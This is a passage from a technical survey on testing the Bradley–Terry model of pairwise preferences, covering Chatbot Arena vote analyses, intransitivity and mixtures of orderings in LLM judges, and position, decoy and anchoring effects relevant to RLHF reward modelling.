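A high rate of transitivity shows that a reward could put the options in nearly the right order, but Bradley–Terry also predicts the size of each majority. Makur and Singh (2024), in *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model*, developed a test of the full model. They first estimate a strength w for every item and then measure how far the preference rates are from the ones these strengths imply, using the sum over pairs of

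[(w(a) + w(b)) · P(a,b) − w(a)]².

Each term is zero when P(a,b) equals w(a)/(w(a) + w(b)). The true rates are unknown, and squaring the observed rates would count sampling noise as misfit. The test therefore estimates P(a,b)² as wins × (wins − 1) / (k(k − 1)), which is correct on average, where k is the number of votes on the pair and must be at least two.

To decide whether the sum is too large, the test compares it with sums from data that follow the Bradley–Terry model. Such data can be simulated or made by shuffling the real votes. The shuffling procedure follows a chain of lost comparisons, in which b beat a, c beat b and so on, back to its starting point, then reverses every result in that loop. Under the model, a loop and its reverse are equally likely, so repeated reversals leave the statistical pattern unchanged. If the original votes have a larger sum than 95% of the shuffled sets,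 the test rejects the model.

The test pools small deviations across many pairs. When every pair among n items has k votes, it can detect a typical deviation in the preference rates of about 1/√(nk), up to a constant factor. Makur and Singh proved that no test can improve on this by more than a constant factor. With 100 items and four votes per pair, 1/√(nk) is 0.05, even though four votes are too few to estimate the preference rate for any single pair accurately.

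They applied the test to sport. Results between eight cricket teams from 1999 to 2017 mostly failed it, partly because teams do better at home. Results between fifteen American football teams fitted well over short periods but not over long ones, presumably because the teams' strengths changed. Both kinds of failure can occur without a cycle. Home advantage is a context effect, and its counterpart in RLHF would be an advantage for the response shown first. The counterpart of changing team strengths would be a drift in annotators' standards during a long data collection.

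A rejection may also mean only that the logistic curve has the wrong shape. *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models* (Makur and Singh, 2025) extended the approach to a wide class of known curves, including Thurstone's normal curve. If data fail under several different curves, the problem is more likely to be the assumption of a single scale than the shape of the curve.

### Votes between language models

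The largest public source of closed loops of comparisons (A against B, B against C, C against A) is Chatbot Arena, a website where users send a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Votes on the same two models accumulate over many prompts and users, so the data can be used to test whether one score per model is enough to explain the votes.

*Ranking Unraveled* (Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues, 2025) reports 393 cycles in the majority results among 57 Arena models and 19 among 11 models in a smaller data set called SLAM. These are about 1.3% of the 29,260 possible triples in Arena and 11.5% of the 165 in SLAM. The Arena share is a lower bound, since pairs without votes cannot be part of a cycle. Both counts are significantly lower than judges choosing at random would produce, but that is weak evidence about Bradley–Terry because counting cycles this way treats a narrow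 majority as a settled preference. SLAM has only about 52 votes per pair. With that many votes, a model that truly wins 55% of the time has the worse record in roughly one sample out of four, so many of the 19 cycles could be noise.

*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) used 1.8 million Arena votes to test whether Bradley–Terry predicts the size of majorities. For each pair of models, it compared the log-odds in direct contests with the log-odds implied by both models' results against shared opponents. Under Bradley–Terry the two are equal, so a line fitted to the direct log-odds against the implied ones has slope 1. The slope was 0.99 for models from different laboratories, 1.28 for two versions of the same model, and 1.23 for two sizes from the same generation. Votes between closely related models were therefore more lopsided than Bradley–Terry predicts. For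 example, Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of 7,797 decisive votes, while the indirect results implied 60.3%.

A joint fit of scores and a multiplier for each kind of pair put the log-odds between versions at 1.37 times what Bradley–Terry allows. The estimate uses only 17 pairs of versions and falls to about 1.2 when ties count as half a win for each side. A later release of Arena votes, with newer models, gave 1.24, though the interval for versions alone included 1.

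One explanation is that Thurstone's assumption of uncorrelated impressions fails here. Two versions of a model share most of their quirks, so a voter who happens to like one version's answer will tend to like the other's. The shared part of these impressions cancels in the comparison, which leaves less noise, so the better version wins more often. If impressions of unrelated models are uncorrelated, a multiplier of 1.37 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.47 between impressions of the two versions.

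This kind of failure breaks strong stochastic transitivity without creating a cycle. Suppose three models have scores 0.6, 0.1 and 0, and the first two are versions of the same model. With the multiplier, the first beats the second 66.5% of the time. The second beats the third 52.5% of the time, and the first beats the third 64.6% of the time, which is less often than it beats the second. No single scale with a fixed curve can produce these rates, but the scores still order the models correctly, so the leaderboard hardly changed when Bakshi and colleagues corrected for related models.

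They also fitted a general preference model, which can represent cycles. It predicted held-out votes at most 0.02% better than Bradley–Terry, and did worse on pairs of models it had not seen. Cycles between models thus seem to contribute little to Arena votes. However, average predictive accuracy is a coarse measure, and the preference model could represent only simple patterns of cycles.

None of this directly measures preferences between individual responses, which a reward model has to predict. Three models can form a cycle because each is best at a different kind of prompt, even if the preferences within every prompt fit Bradley–Terry. Cycles between particular responses may also average out over prompts. The effect of similarity could matter a good deal, since two responses sampled from one policy for the same prompt are closely related. In an older set of human comparisons between summaries,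 Bakshi and colleagues found a multiplier of 1.17 for summaries from the same policy, but the effect did not appear in the training portion of the data alone, and they treat the question as unresolved.

### How much annotators disagree, and what it implies

Hui and Berberich also report agreement between workers in the crowdsourcing experiment as Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when judges agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.498 for forced choices and 0.253 when ties were allowed. Given how often workers used each answer, these values imply that two workers agreed on about 75% of pairs in the first case and 51% in the second. Part of the drop comes from having a third answer to choose, and part presumably from workers who differ over how large a difference must be to rule out a tie.

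An agreement rate like this has at least two possible explanations. Suppose two workers agree on a pair about 75% of the time. All workers may share one reward and pick the better document with probability 0.85, independently on every occasion. Or 85% of workers may always prefer one document and 15% always prefer the other. With one judgement per worker, the data look the same in both cases. Asking the same workers again would distinguish them, because workers would repeat their own answers about 75% of the time in the first case and every time in the second.

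A vague question adds to the disagreement. Amidei describes an annotator who prefers one sentence to a second and the second to a third for grammar, but the third to the first for fluency. The annotator ranks the sentences consistently on each criterion, but switching between criteria produces a cycle. Two annotators can also disagree because they use different criteria. Both problems can easily arise when annotators are told to pick the response that is better overall.

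Data sets that record who gave each judgement can show whether a person's tastes are stable across responses. In PRISM, 1,396 people rated two to four answers from different models on one screen. Bakshi and colleagues found that, after removing average effects, a person's ratings of related answers moved together. The correlation was 0.50 for versions of one model and 0.14 for unrelated models. This is evidence against the assumption of independent personal biases that Sun and colleagues use to derive Bradley–Terry, although part of the correlation may come from the prompt. PRISM cannot reveal cycles within a screen, because numerical ratings always put the answers in order. In MultiPref, a smaller set of human comparisons with randomized pairings, people also chose more decisively between related models, but there were too few such comparisons to confirm the effect.

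Stable differences between people could produce the whole Arena pattern without any individual violating Bradley–Terry. Suppose one model is better than another by 1, and half the voters add 2 to the score of every brief answer while the other half subtract 2. If both models write briefly, the style terms cancel and the better one wins 73% of the time. If only the better model is brief, half the voters see a gap of 3 and the rest a gap of −1, so it wins 61% of the time. Models from one family share a style more often than unrelated models do, which alone would make votes between them look more decisive. Bakshi and colleagues could not separate this explanation from an effect of similarity within a single vote.

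Annotators with fixed, consistent rankings can disagree on every pair, so disagreement is not evidence that any individual is intransitive. Annotators can also agree completely and still be intransitive. If all of them preferred a to b, b to c and c to a, no reward could represent their preferences. To tell these cases apart, the same people have to judge every pair in a loop several times, with enough other material in between that they do not answer from memory.

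## Consistency tests on AI judges

Getting people to judge every pair in a loop several times is slow and expensive. It is cheap with an AI judge, a language model that picks the better of two responses. Each call is separate, so earlier answers cannot influence later ones. If the answer is a single token, such as "1" or "2", researchers can often skip the repeated calls and read the preference probability directly from the model's next-token probabilities.

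The results also bear directly on RLHF because language models now widely stand in for human labellers in training, as Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) note in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*. A reward model trained on such labels has to fit the judge's preferences, whatever people's own preferences are like.

### How often judges produce cycles

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, made an early measurement with AlpacaEval, a set of instructions for comparing chat models. They took responses from 20 models and used GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo as judges. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, twice per order, and Xu and colleagues averaged the resulting probabilities. They then counted cycles for four triples of models, chosen so that the gaps in quality differed:

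| Gap between first and second model | Gap between second and third model | Cycles, GPT-4-Turbo | Cycles, GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| large | large | 4.0% | 21.4% |
| large | small | 6.0% | 22.5% |
| small | large | 4.0% | 22.9% |
| small | small | 8.5% | 20.9% |

Even when the models it compared differed greatly, GPT-3.5-Turbo did little better than coin flips, which would produce cycles on 25% of instructions. Xu and colleagues suspect that it could not tell the responses apart and mostly followed biases, such as favoring the response in one position. GPT-4-Turbo was far more consistent, and it produced cycles most often when the models were similar.

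Random sampling of answers cannot explain GPT-4-Turbo's cycles, because Xu and colleagues used its token probabilities. Near-ties might explain them, since a judge that is nearly indifferent among three responses can produce a cycle through tiny deviations from a single scale. Near-indifference is most likely when the models are similar.

For this reason, Xu and colleagues also used a soft measure of deviation. For each pair in a triple, they use the additivity of log-odds to predict the preference probability from the other two pairs. They then compare the prediction with the judge's actual probability using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two are equal and grows as they move apart. The triple's deviation is the average over its three pairs. If a judge prefers a to b and b to c with probability 0.9 each, but a to c with probability only 0.6, the deviation is large even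 though there is no cycle.

The soft deviation ranged from 0.11 to 0.14 for GPT-4-Turbo and was about 0.26 for GPT-3.5-Turbo. It is close to a direct measure of misfit, but it can exaggerate the misfit when the judge is nearly certain. For example, if a judge prefers a to c with probability 0.999 and b to c with probability 0.9999, the two probabilities are practically the same, but under Bradley–Terry they imply that the judge prefers a to b only 9% of the time.

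When Xu and colleagues averaged the preferences over all instructions, they found no cycles among the 20 models. Ranking the models by their win rate against one fixed opponent gave a rank correlation of 95.0% with Chatbot Arena, which rose to 96.4% when they fitted Bradley–Terry scores to comparisons between every pair of models. These results support using Bradley–Terry scores for leaderboards but, like the Arena votes, they provide little evidence about preferences between responses to a single prompt.

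Both judges date from 2023, but later measurements have found similar cycle rates, with large differences between judges. Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, tested judges on long answers to open-ended questions and took the majority of three calls at temperature 0, which makes a model's output least random. The violation rate was 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 Scout and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. These differences are hard to see in accuracy figures, since all three judges agreed with the human choice on 68 to 69% of pairs.

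Jahan and colleagues call a triple untestable when the response shared by the first two comparisons wins both, because the result of the third comparison cannot then complete a cycle. If the reported rates exclude such triples, they are higher than they would be over all triples.

Tripathi and colleagues ran a similar test on UltraFeedback, a public data set often used for preference training, and varied the order of the responses. Llama 3 8B produced cycles in 10.8% of samples and Llama 3 70B in 7.6%. When the judges assessed only how well the responses followed instructions, the rates fell to 8.5% and 6.0%. They also list HelpSteer2, another public preference data set, as part of the test, but give rates only for UltraFeedback. Neither Tripathi and colleagues nor Jahan and colleagues estimate how many cycles near-ties alone would produce.

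The way a judge answers also affects the rate of intransitivity. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports a rate of only 2.0% for GPT-4o when it compared responses on a five-point scale and the researchers took the mean of its probability distribution over the five points. In the same paper, letting judges reason before they answered made pairwise comparisons more accurate but also more intransitive. So we can't assume that judges that reason at length, as many newer ones do, will be more consistent just because they are more accurate. *ELSPR* (2025) reports that changing the prompt has helped little and instead proposes filtering cycles out of judges' training data.

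Even if only a small share of triples are cycles, most prompts can be affected when there are many responses. Ten responses form 120 triples, so a rate of 4% means nearly five cycles per prompt on average. *Back to Blackwell* (2026) examined 100 prompts with responses from a small Qwen model and found that, with enough responses, the judge's preferences often contained a cycle. Often no response beat all the others. Scoring each item of a checklist separately reduced both problems but did not eliminate them.

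The share of cyclic triples can stay constant as the number of items n grows, even if a judge follows Bradley–Terry exactly. In *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi et al., 2026), three small models judged which of two homeless households or emergency patients should have priority, and their share stayed about the same as n grew. In a Bradley–Terry model with equally spaced rewards, the share shrinks as 1/n² because most pairs become very lopsided. But the study varied n by drawing random subsets of the same items, and a random triple from a random subset is a random triple from the whole set. This sampling would keep the share constant for any judge, so the result isn't evidence against Bradley–Terry.

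### Testing every single scale at once

A stronger test has to distinguish real violations of a single scale from near-ties and sampling noise. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) collected data for such a test in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. They gave seven open-weight models four tasks with 50 items each: which joke is funnier, which person a self-driving car should sacrifice, which US city has more people, and which isotope has the longer half-life. Each model compared all 1,225 pairs in every task, under four prompts and in both orders, with repeated samples for each combination. They labelled the options with random letters so that a bias towards "A" could not favour any item.

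The test concerns strong stochastic transitivity. Chawla and colleagues first order the items by Borda score, the average rate at which an item wins. For every triple a, b, c in that order, they calculate

max(0, max(P(a,b), P(b,c)) − P(a,c)).

This is how far a's win rate against c falls below the larger of the other two win rates. The deficit is the average of this shortfall over all 19,600 triples.

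Sampling noise alone makes the deficit positive, so the test estimates how large it would be if a single scale were correct. It fits the best non-decreasing curve from differences in Borda score to preference probabilities, simulates 1,000 data sets from that curve with the same number of comparisons, and calculates the deficit in each. The approach adapts a method from Singh and Davidov's *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024). Because the curve can have any non-decreasing shape, a rejection cannot be due merely to the logistic form of Bradley–Terry, and it also applies to Thurstone's simplest case.

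The observed deficit was significantly larger than the simulated deficits for nearly every model and task. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

Different prompts might produce different orderings, and pooling them could create violations, so Chawla and colleagues repeated the test separately for each of the eight combinations of prompt and presentation order. Every test still rejected a single scale at the 5% level, and most reached the smallest p-value that 1,000 simulations allow.

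The violations varied much more in size than in statistical significance. For Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations, the median excess over the simulated deficit was 0.0002, which is negligible. For OLMo 3 7B on the moral dilemmas it was 0.092, so a's win rate against c typically fell short by about nine percentage points more than in the simulation. Gemma 4 31B, one of the newer models, had an excess of about 0.01 on jokes and 0.03 on the dilemmas. Six of the seven models had their largest excess on the dilemmas.

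However, the controls do not rule out position bias and prompt mixing together. Chawla and colleagues numbered the items and put the lower-numbered item of each pair first in half of the combinations and the higher-numbered item first in the other half. Within a single combination, a preference for the first position therefore helps an item against some opponents and hurts it against others. Suppose a, b and c have rewards 1, 0.3 and 0, and appearing first adds 0.2 to an item's reward. If c appears first against both others and a appears first against b, a beats b 71% of the time but beats c only 69% of the time. This violates strong stochastic transitivity, even though Bradley–Terry holds exactly apart from the bonus. Pooling both orders removes the effect of a constant bonus, but the pooled test also mixes prompts. A test that fixed the prompt and averaged over the two orders would rule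 out both explanations.

The simulation assumes that noise is independent and has the same distribution for every item. When that assumption fails, choices based on a single reward can also violate strong stochastic transitivity. For example, a model that knows less about one city than about others may have a noisier impression of it, which can cause violations. Correlated impressions can too, as Bakshi and colleagues found with related models in Arena votes. Borda differences also only approximate differences in reward, and Chawla and colleagues justify the approximation for items whose rewards are close together. The test is good evidence that these models' choices do not come from one score plus independent, identically distributed noise, but it does not establish that no scalar reward could put the items in order.

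### Several orderings in one model

Chawla and colleagues propose that a model's choices come from a mixture of consistent orderings, much like pooled choices from a divided population. In each comparison, the model uses ordering k with probability πₖ. It then answers at random with probability αₖ and otherwise follows Bradley–Terry with the rewards rₖ of that ordering. The overall preference probability is

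P(a,b) = Σₖ πₖ [αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) σ(rₖ(a) − rₖ(b))].

They allowed up to five orderings and tested the predictions on pairs left out of the fit. In most cases, the mixture predicted these pairs at least as well as a single Bradley–Terry model, with or without random answers. The gains were largest for moral dilemmas and half-lives.

Chawla and colleagues counted the orderings with an effective number that equals 1 when a single ordering has all the weight and rises as the weight spreads. This number ranged from 1 to almost 5. Multiple orderings also appeared in the factual tasks, where they can hardly represent different values. DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver third among the 50 cities in two of its orderings and 41st in the dominant one. Chawla and colleagues attribute this to persistent confusion about particular items.

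The mixture does not explain all the violations. In eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, the fit put essentially all the weight on one ordering. One of these was Gemma 4 31B on the moral dilemmas, whose choices still failed the test of a single scale. Something else, such as unequal or correlated noise, must cause the violations in that case.

For the moral dilemmas, Chawla and colleagues also fitted the mixture to human choices from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about self-driving cars. The effective number of orderings was about 2.6. The largest, with 59% of the weight, protected children and pregnant women. A second, with 26%, protected doctors, executives and others of high status, and the remaining 15% followed neither pattern. The data pool choices from many people, so the mix of orderings probably reflects disagreement between them and doesn't show whether each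 person is consistent.

Gemma 4 31B's single ordering resembled that of the largest human group, with a rank correlation of 0.68. A judge like this could produce preference data that fit a single reward better than human labels do. But the data would leave out the minority's judgements, so a Bradley–Terry model fitted to them would describe what people want less accurately.

A mixture of orderings must satisfy the inequalities that Regenwetter and colleagues tested on human choices. A held-out prediction test does not check these inequalities, which rule out a cycle in which each option beats the next 90% of the time, however many orderings the mixture contains.

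Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested whether a mixture of orderings could exactly reproduce the choice probabilities of GPT-5.2 and four other models. The models compared violations of seven moral principles, such as fairness and loyalty, at six levels of severity and in two presentation orders. This gave 60 sets of 21 preference probabilities, read from the first token of the answer. A single ordering agreed with the model's preference on every pair in 36 sets, but any mixture of orderings could reproduce the probabilities in only 13. GPT-5.2 did best, with 10 of its 12 sets fitting a single ordering and 5 fitting a mixture.

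This is evidence against mixtures as a complete explanation, but a model can fail the exact test by a small margin. If it prefers x to y and y to z with probability 0.99 each, and x to z with probability 0.97, no mixture of orderings reproduces all three probabilities, although the model clearly ranks x above y and y above z. So Chawla and colleagues' finding that mixtures often predict better than a single ordering can still hold.

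Averaging again hid the failures. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's probabilities over severity and presentation order, the averages for four of the five models fitted both a single ranking and a mixture of rankings. For three of them, the ranking from the averages matched none of the rankings from the separate sets. All five models answered without reasoning first, so the results may not apply to judges that reason before answering.

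Models can be much more transitive when the choices are simpler. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve models to choose between investments described only by expected return and risk, and found transitivity at or near its maximum. The strength of the models' preferences still changed with the position of an option or the presence of an irrelevant third option. A model has much less opportunity to switch criteria when comparing options on two numerical attributes than when comparing jokes, moral violations or long answers.

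### Whether one utility fits stated payments

Bradley–Terry requires both a consistent order and additive reward differences. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) used money amounts to test a similar requirement in six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Each model read a description of a person's preferences and then answered two kinds of question about flights, apartments and hotel rooms. It stated the most the person would pay for an item and, given two priced offers, how much the second price would have to change to make the person indifferent between them.

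If a single utility U, measured in dollars, lies behind the answers, the two kinds must agree. For item x at price p and item y at price q, the price change should be

[U(y) − q] − [U(x) − p].

Suppose a person would pay up to $400 for a flight that costs $300 and up to $480 for one that costs $350. The second offer is better by $30, so its price would have to rise by $30 to make the two equally good. Ford and colleagues let each item take any value, so a poor choice of features cannot cause a failure. They asked each question 15 times and compared the average answers with the best-fitting utility.

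Five of the six models failed the test in all nine combinations of item type and preference description, and Qwen 3.6 27B failed in four. Even with the best-fitting values, the typical error was 1.6 to 6.1% of the price for flights and apartments, and 19 to 45% for hotels. The hotel questions had a different structure, so the larger errors do not show that models are worse at judging hotels.

Most of the disagreement was between direct comparisons of two offers and the values given to the separate items. Depending on the model, the two methods differed significantly in 42 to 88% of cases and clearly favoured opposite offers in 2 to 13%. For GPT-5.5, they differed significantly in 83% of cases but clearly favoured opposite offers in only one of 48.

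A second check used only comparisons between offers. The price change from a to c should equal the change from a to b plus the change from b to c, which is the dollar counterpart of additive log-odds. The sums failed to match in 6% of cases for Qwen and 69% for Claude Opus 4.8. The inconsistency persisted after averaging over repeated answers, but in these comparisons it mainly affected the size of preferences and rarely reversed the preferred offer.

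These results are evidence against treating scores and comparisons from the same judge as measurements of one underlying reward, even with models from 2026. They do not reject Bradley–Terry itself, because stated payments are not choice probabilities. A model could give incoherent dollar amounts and still choose between responses as Bradley–Terry describes. Ford and colleagues collected no human answers, and people's stated payments also depend on how a question is framed, so it is unclear whether the models are less consistent than the people they stand in for.

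## Experiments on order, decoy and anchoring effects

The order of the two responses, a third response on the screen, or something the annotator saw earlier can change the preference probability. Each of these effects violates the assumption that comparisons do not depend on context.

### Order as a constant bonus

Gustav Fechner observed in 1860 that when people compare two weights, the result depends on which one they lift first, as *A perceptual glitch in serial perception generates temporal distortions* recounts. The simplest model of such an effect adds a constant h to the reward difference in favour of whichever response comes first:

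log-odds of a over b = r(a) − r(b) + h when a comes first,

log-odds of a over b = r(a) − r(b) − h when b comes first.

A negative h means that the second position has the advantage. Researchers usually estimate h by showing the same pairs in both orders.

If the order of responses is not randomized, the bonus for appearing first can create a cycle by itself. For example, if responses a, b and c are equally good, h = 0.5, and the data set always shows a before b, b before c, and c before a, then annotators prefer a to b, b to c, and c to a, each 62% of the time.

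Random order removes this cycle and does little harm to the fit. If each order occurs half the time, true reward differences of 1 and 2 lead to these preference rates for the better response:

| True difference | Better response first | Better response second | Average | Log-odds of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.8% | 62.2% | 72.0% | 0.945 |
| 2 | 92.4% | 81.8% | 87.1% | 1.909 |

If log-odds still added up exactly, two steps of 0.945 would give 1.889 (a preference rate of 86.9%) instead of 1.909 (87.1%). Even if we knew the other two rates exactly, we would need about 90,000 judgements of this pair for the gap to reach two standard errors.

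Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, proved that the misfit is nevertheless real. If h is not zero and the comparisons contain a triangle, no reward reproduces the averaged probabilities, except for special combinations of scores. For small h, a true difference D appears as roughly

D − (h²/2) · tanh(D/2),

where tanh is an S-shaped function between −1 and 1. The error therefore grows with the square of h. With h = 2.4, differences of 1 and 2 appear as only 0.334 and 0.822, and additivity clearly fails. Shrinking a reward has the same effect on the policy as raising the price β of departing from the reference policy. Training would therefore change the policy less on prompts where the labels are very sensitive to order.

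When both orders are equally common, the average favours a exactly when r(a) is greater than r(b), however large the bonus h is and even if it differs from pair to pair. So a bonus of this form on top of a single reward cannot produce the cycles found in GPT-4-Turbo's preferences after averaging over both orders.

### When position depends on the response

Suppose developers always show a detailed response first and a brief one second. The two responses are equally good, and h is again 0.5. Annotators choose the detailed response 62% of the time, and the fitted reward gives detail a bonus of 0.5. More data of the same kind only make this wrong estimate more precise, and the policy learns to write longer responses.

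Order effects are hard to diagnose after the data have been collected. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), a set of human comparisons for training reward models, annotators favoured the second response by 5.1%. They may have been swayed by reading it last, but stronger models may also have written more of the second responses. In that case, correcting for position would remove a real difference in quality.

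Cai and colleagues tested the effect of unbalanced order in data from AI judges. For five order-sensitive judges on three benchmarks, they kept all judgements made in one order and 5% of those made in the other, then used the remaining data to predict held-out human choices. A pooled fit that ignored both order and the judge's identity became markedly worse, while fits with a separate h for each judge remained stable.

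### How large position bias is in people and AI judges

Position seems to have only a small effect when people compare texts. Even if it caused all of the imbalance in HelpSteer2-Preference, h would be only about 0.1 in magnitude for evenly matched responses. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) allows a direct comparison between people and models, because both judged responses in random order. People picked the second response almost exactly half the time, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked it more than 60% of the time.

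An older benchmark supports the same conclusion. *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (Koo, Lee and colleagues, 2023) measured how often an evaluator chose the same position in both orders of a pair. Random choices would give each position about 25%. Crowd workers chose the position they favoured more in both orders 20% of the time, while several of the language models exceeded 60%. People may also have a weaker tendency to favour one position that their explicit answers don't show. In *First Is Best*, participants favoured the first option on an automatic association test but not when asked directly.

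Position has more influence in lists. In 2009 the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange began showing answers with equal scores in random order instead of oldest first. *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems* (2019) used this change as a natural experiment and found that users were up to 30% more likely to choose an older answer when it was listed first than when the order was random.

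AI judges differ enormously, even in the direction of their bias. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, had fifteen judges compare short factual answers in both orders and fitted a position term for each. A selection of the results follows, with the rate at which each judge would pick the first of two equally good answers:

| Judge | Fitted h | First answer chosen |
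|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-chat | −2.40 | 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | −1.30 | 21% |
| GPT-4o mini | −0.84 | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V4-pro | +0.01 | 50% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.05 | 51% |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.95 | 72% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +1.36 | 80% |

The estimate for Claude Opus 4.8 comes from a single set of 30 answers, but more capable models evidently still show position bias. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 both identified the five best answers without error despite this bias, because every answer appeared equally often in each position.

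Order effects also depend on the task. In *PerSo* (2026), fifteen models chose between two persuaders presented in random order. Twelve models picked the first persuader between 45% and 58% of the time, while the other three favoured the second, picking it 60% to 65.5% of the time.

Some common measures don't separate position bias from indifference. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reports that position decided between 8% and 84% of a model's choices, with a median of 40%. But a model that chose at random would pick the same position in both orders half the time, so a 40% share is not in itself evidence of bias. The same study provides better evidence: in 18 of 27 runs, the model chose a text at significantly different rates depending on whether it came first or second.

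The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that position bias is largest when the responses are similar in quality. A constant h predicts this. With h = 0.5, swapping the order changes the preference rate by 24 percentage points if the responses have equal rewards, but by less than 2 points if their rewards differ by 4.

Other results contradict a constant h. *Fragile preferences* examined choices between colours and between résumés by three older models, including GPT-4o mini. The models tended to favour the first option when both were good and the second when both were poor. With balanced orders, a bonus that varies this way still cannot reverse a preference, but it shrinks some differences more than others, so the choices can violate strong stochastic transitivity.

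A scalar reward model scores each response separately, so it cannot itself have a position bias, but a general preference model can because it reads both responses together. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) describes one such evaluator that learned to favour the first response even though the order was randomised in its training data. Its accuracy was 94.9% when the preferred response came first and 19.2% when it came second. In 75.8% of pairs, it chose the first response in both orders. Developers can prevent this bias by averaging the model's outputs over both orders, or by building the model so that P(x,a,b) and P(x,b,a) always sum to one.

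### Decoys and near copies

Adding a third option can change how people choose between two options, *a* and *b*, in several ways. In the *attraction effect*, people choose *a* more often after the addition of a decoy that is worse than *a* in every respect but better than *b* in some. In the *similarity effect*, the new option takes its share mainly from the option it most resembles. In the *compromise effect*, people choose an option more often when it becomes the middle one, such as a mid-priced camera after a shop adds a luxury model.

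Each effect changes the ratio between the probabilities of choosing a and b, which Plackett–Luce holds fixed. The attraction effect also violates a weaker condition called regularity, under which adding an option can never raise the probability of choosing another. *Associative Networks in Decision Making* (2026) points out that every random utility model satisfies regularity. In these models, each option has a randomly varying utility that does not depend on the other options, and the person picks the option with the highest utility. Adding an option can stop a from having the highest utility but cannot cause a to have it. Thurstone's model with correlated impressions, for example, can produce the similarity effect but not the attraction effect.

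Decoy effects can arise only when annotators see more than two responses at once. This happens when developers have annotators rank several responses and then extract pairs from the rankings, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) used the same procedure with AI judges, which ranked five responses at a time. Their rankings implied about 149,000 pairwise comparisons.

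The way developers extract pairs from a choice among several responses can change the fitted reward. In the earlier example, two equally good responses, a and b, are shown together with b′, a near copy of b. If b and b′ split b's choices, a is the favourite half the time and the other two a quarter of the time each. If annotators rank all three, a ranks above b half the time, as it should, because under any random utility model a third option cannot change how often a ranks above b. But if developers record only the favourite and pair it with each of the others, a and b are compared only when one of them is the favourite, and a wins two thirds of those comparisons. The fitted reward then puts a above b by 0.69 only because b had a copy. The attraction and compromise effects can change the order of a and b even in a full ranking.

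Researchers first documented the attraction effect in consumer choices in 1982. Later studies found it in hiring decisions, even when participants judged candidates from videos instead of numbers. Some attempts to replicate it have failed, but it appears consistently when experimenters keep the main features of the original design.

That summary comes from *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024) by Valkanova and Yordanov, who looked for the effect in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In one of their tasks, the model had to hire a nurse. The first candidate had three years' experience of clinical decision-making and six of patient care, and the second had the reverse. The decoy had two years of clinical decision-making and five of patient care, which is worse than the first candidate on both counts but better than the second on patient care. They presented the candidates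 in all six orders to average out position bias.

The decoy made both models more likely to choose the candidate it resembled in all six occupations, except that GPT-4 showed the effect for mechanical engineers only after the decoy was moved. The effect was larger on average in GPT-4, which also showed strong signs of the compromise effect. Warning the models about decoys did not remove the bias. These models are now old, and dominance is much easier to see between candidates described by two attributes than between two essays.

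Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) found a different result in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, which tested Jev, a commercial model that reads a text and returns a probability for each category on a list. They registered their hypotheses and analysis before making nearly 300,000 calls to the model. For each text, they took the correct category A and its strongest rival B, added one more category to the list, and measured the change in the log-odds of A against B, which Plackett–Luce predicts will be zero.

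Adding a category of any type changed the log-odds of A over B by more than they varied between identical calls. Even an unrelated category that received at most 0.1% of the probability typically moved them by about 0.2. A category similar to B took probability from B and raised the log-odds of A by 0.10, which is a similarity effect. The data were inconsistent with an attraction effect, which would have lowered the log-odds.

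Adding a paraphrase of B gave the clearest comparison with theory. Under Plackett–Luce, a paraphrase as strong as B would lower A's probability from 0.656 to about 0.49, but it fell only to 0.640. The paraphrase took its share mostly from B, although it received about a third of their combined probability rather than the half expected if they were equally strong.

The rejection of attraction is compatible with the hiring experiments because the categories Rajput and colleagues added were similar to A or B but not dominated by them. They leave tests of dominated decoys and compromises to future work. They also studied text classification, which has correct answers, so their results are only indirect evidence about judges that rank responses.

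### Anchoring by earlier items and displayed opinions

Anchoring experiments usually involve numerical estimates, and people who have just seen a high number tend to give a higher estimate of an unrelated quantity. These findings do not carry over directly to preference labels, because a shift that affects both responses equally cancels in a comparison. If an earlier item makes an annotator one point more generous to everything, the difference between two responses stays the same. An anchoring effect does not cancel if it changes how one response is judged relative to the other, as when a very detailed answer makes the next brief one seem thin. It also may not cancel if annotators score responses one at a time and developers derive the preferences from those scores.

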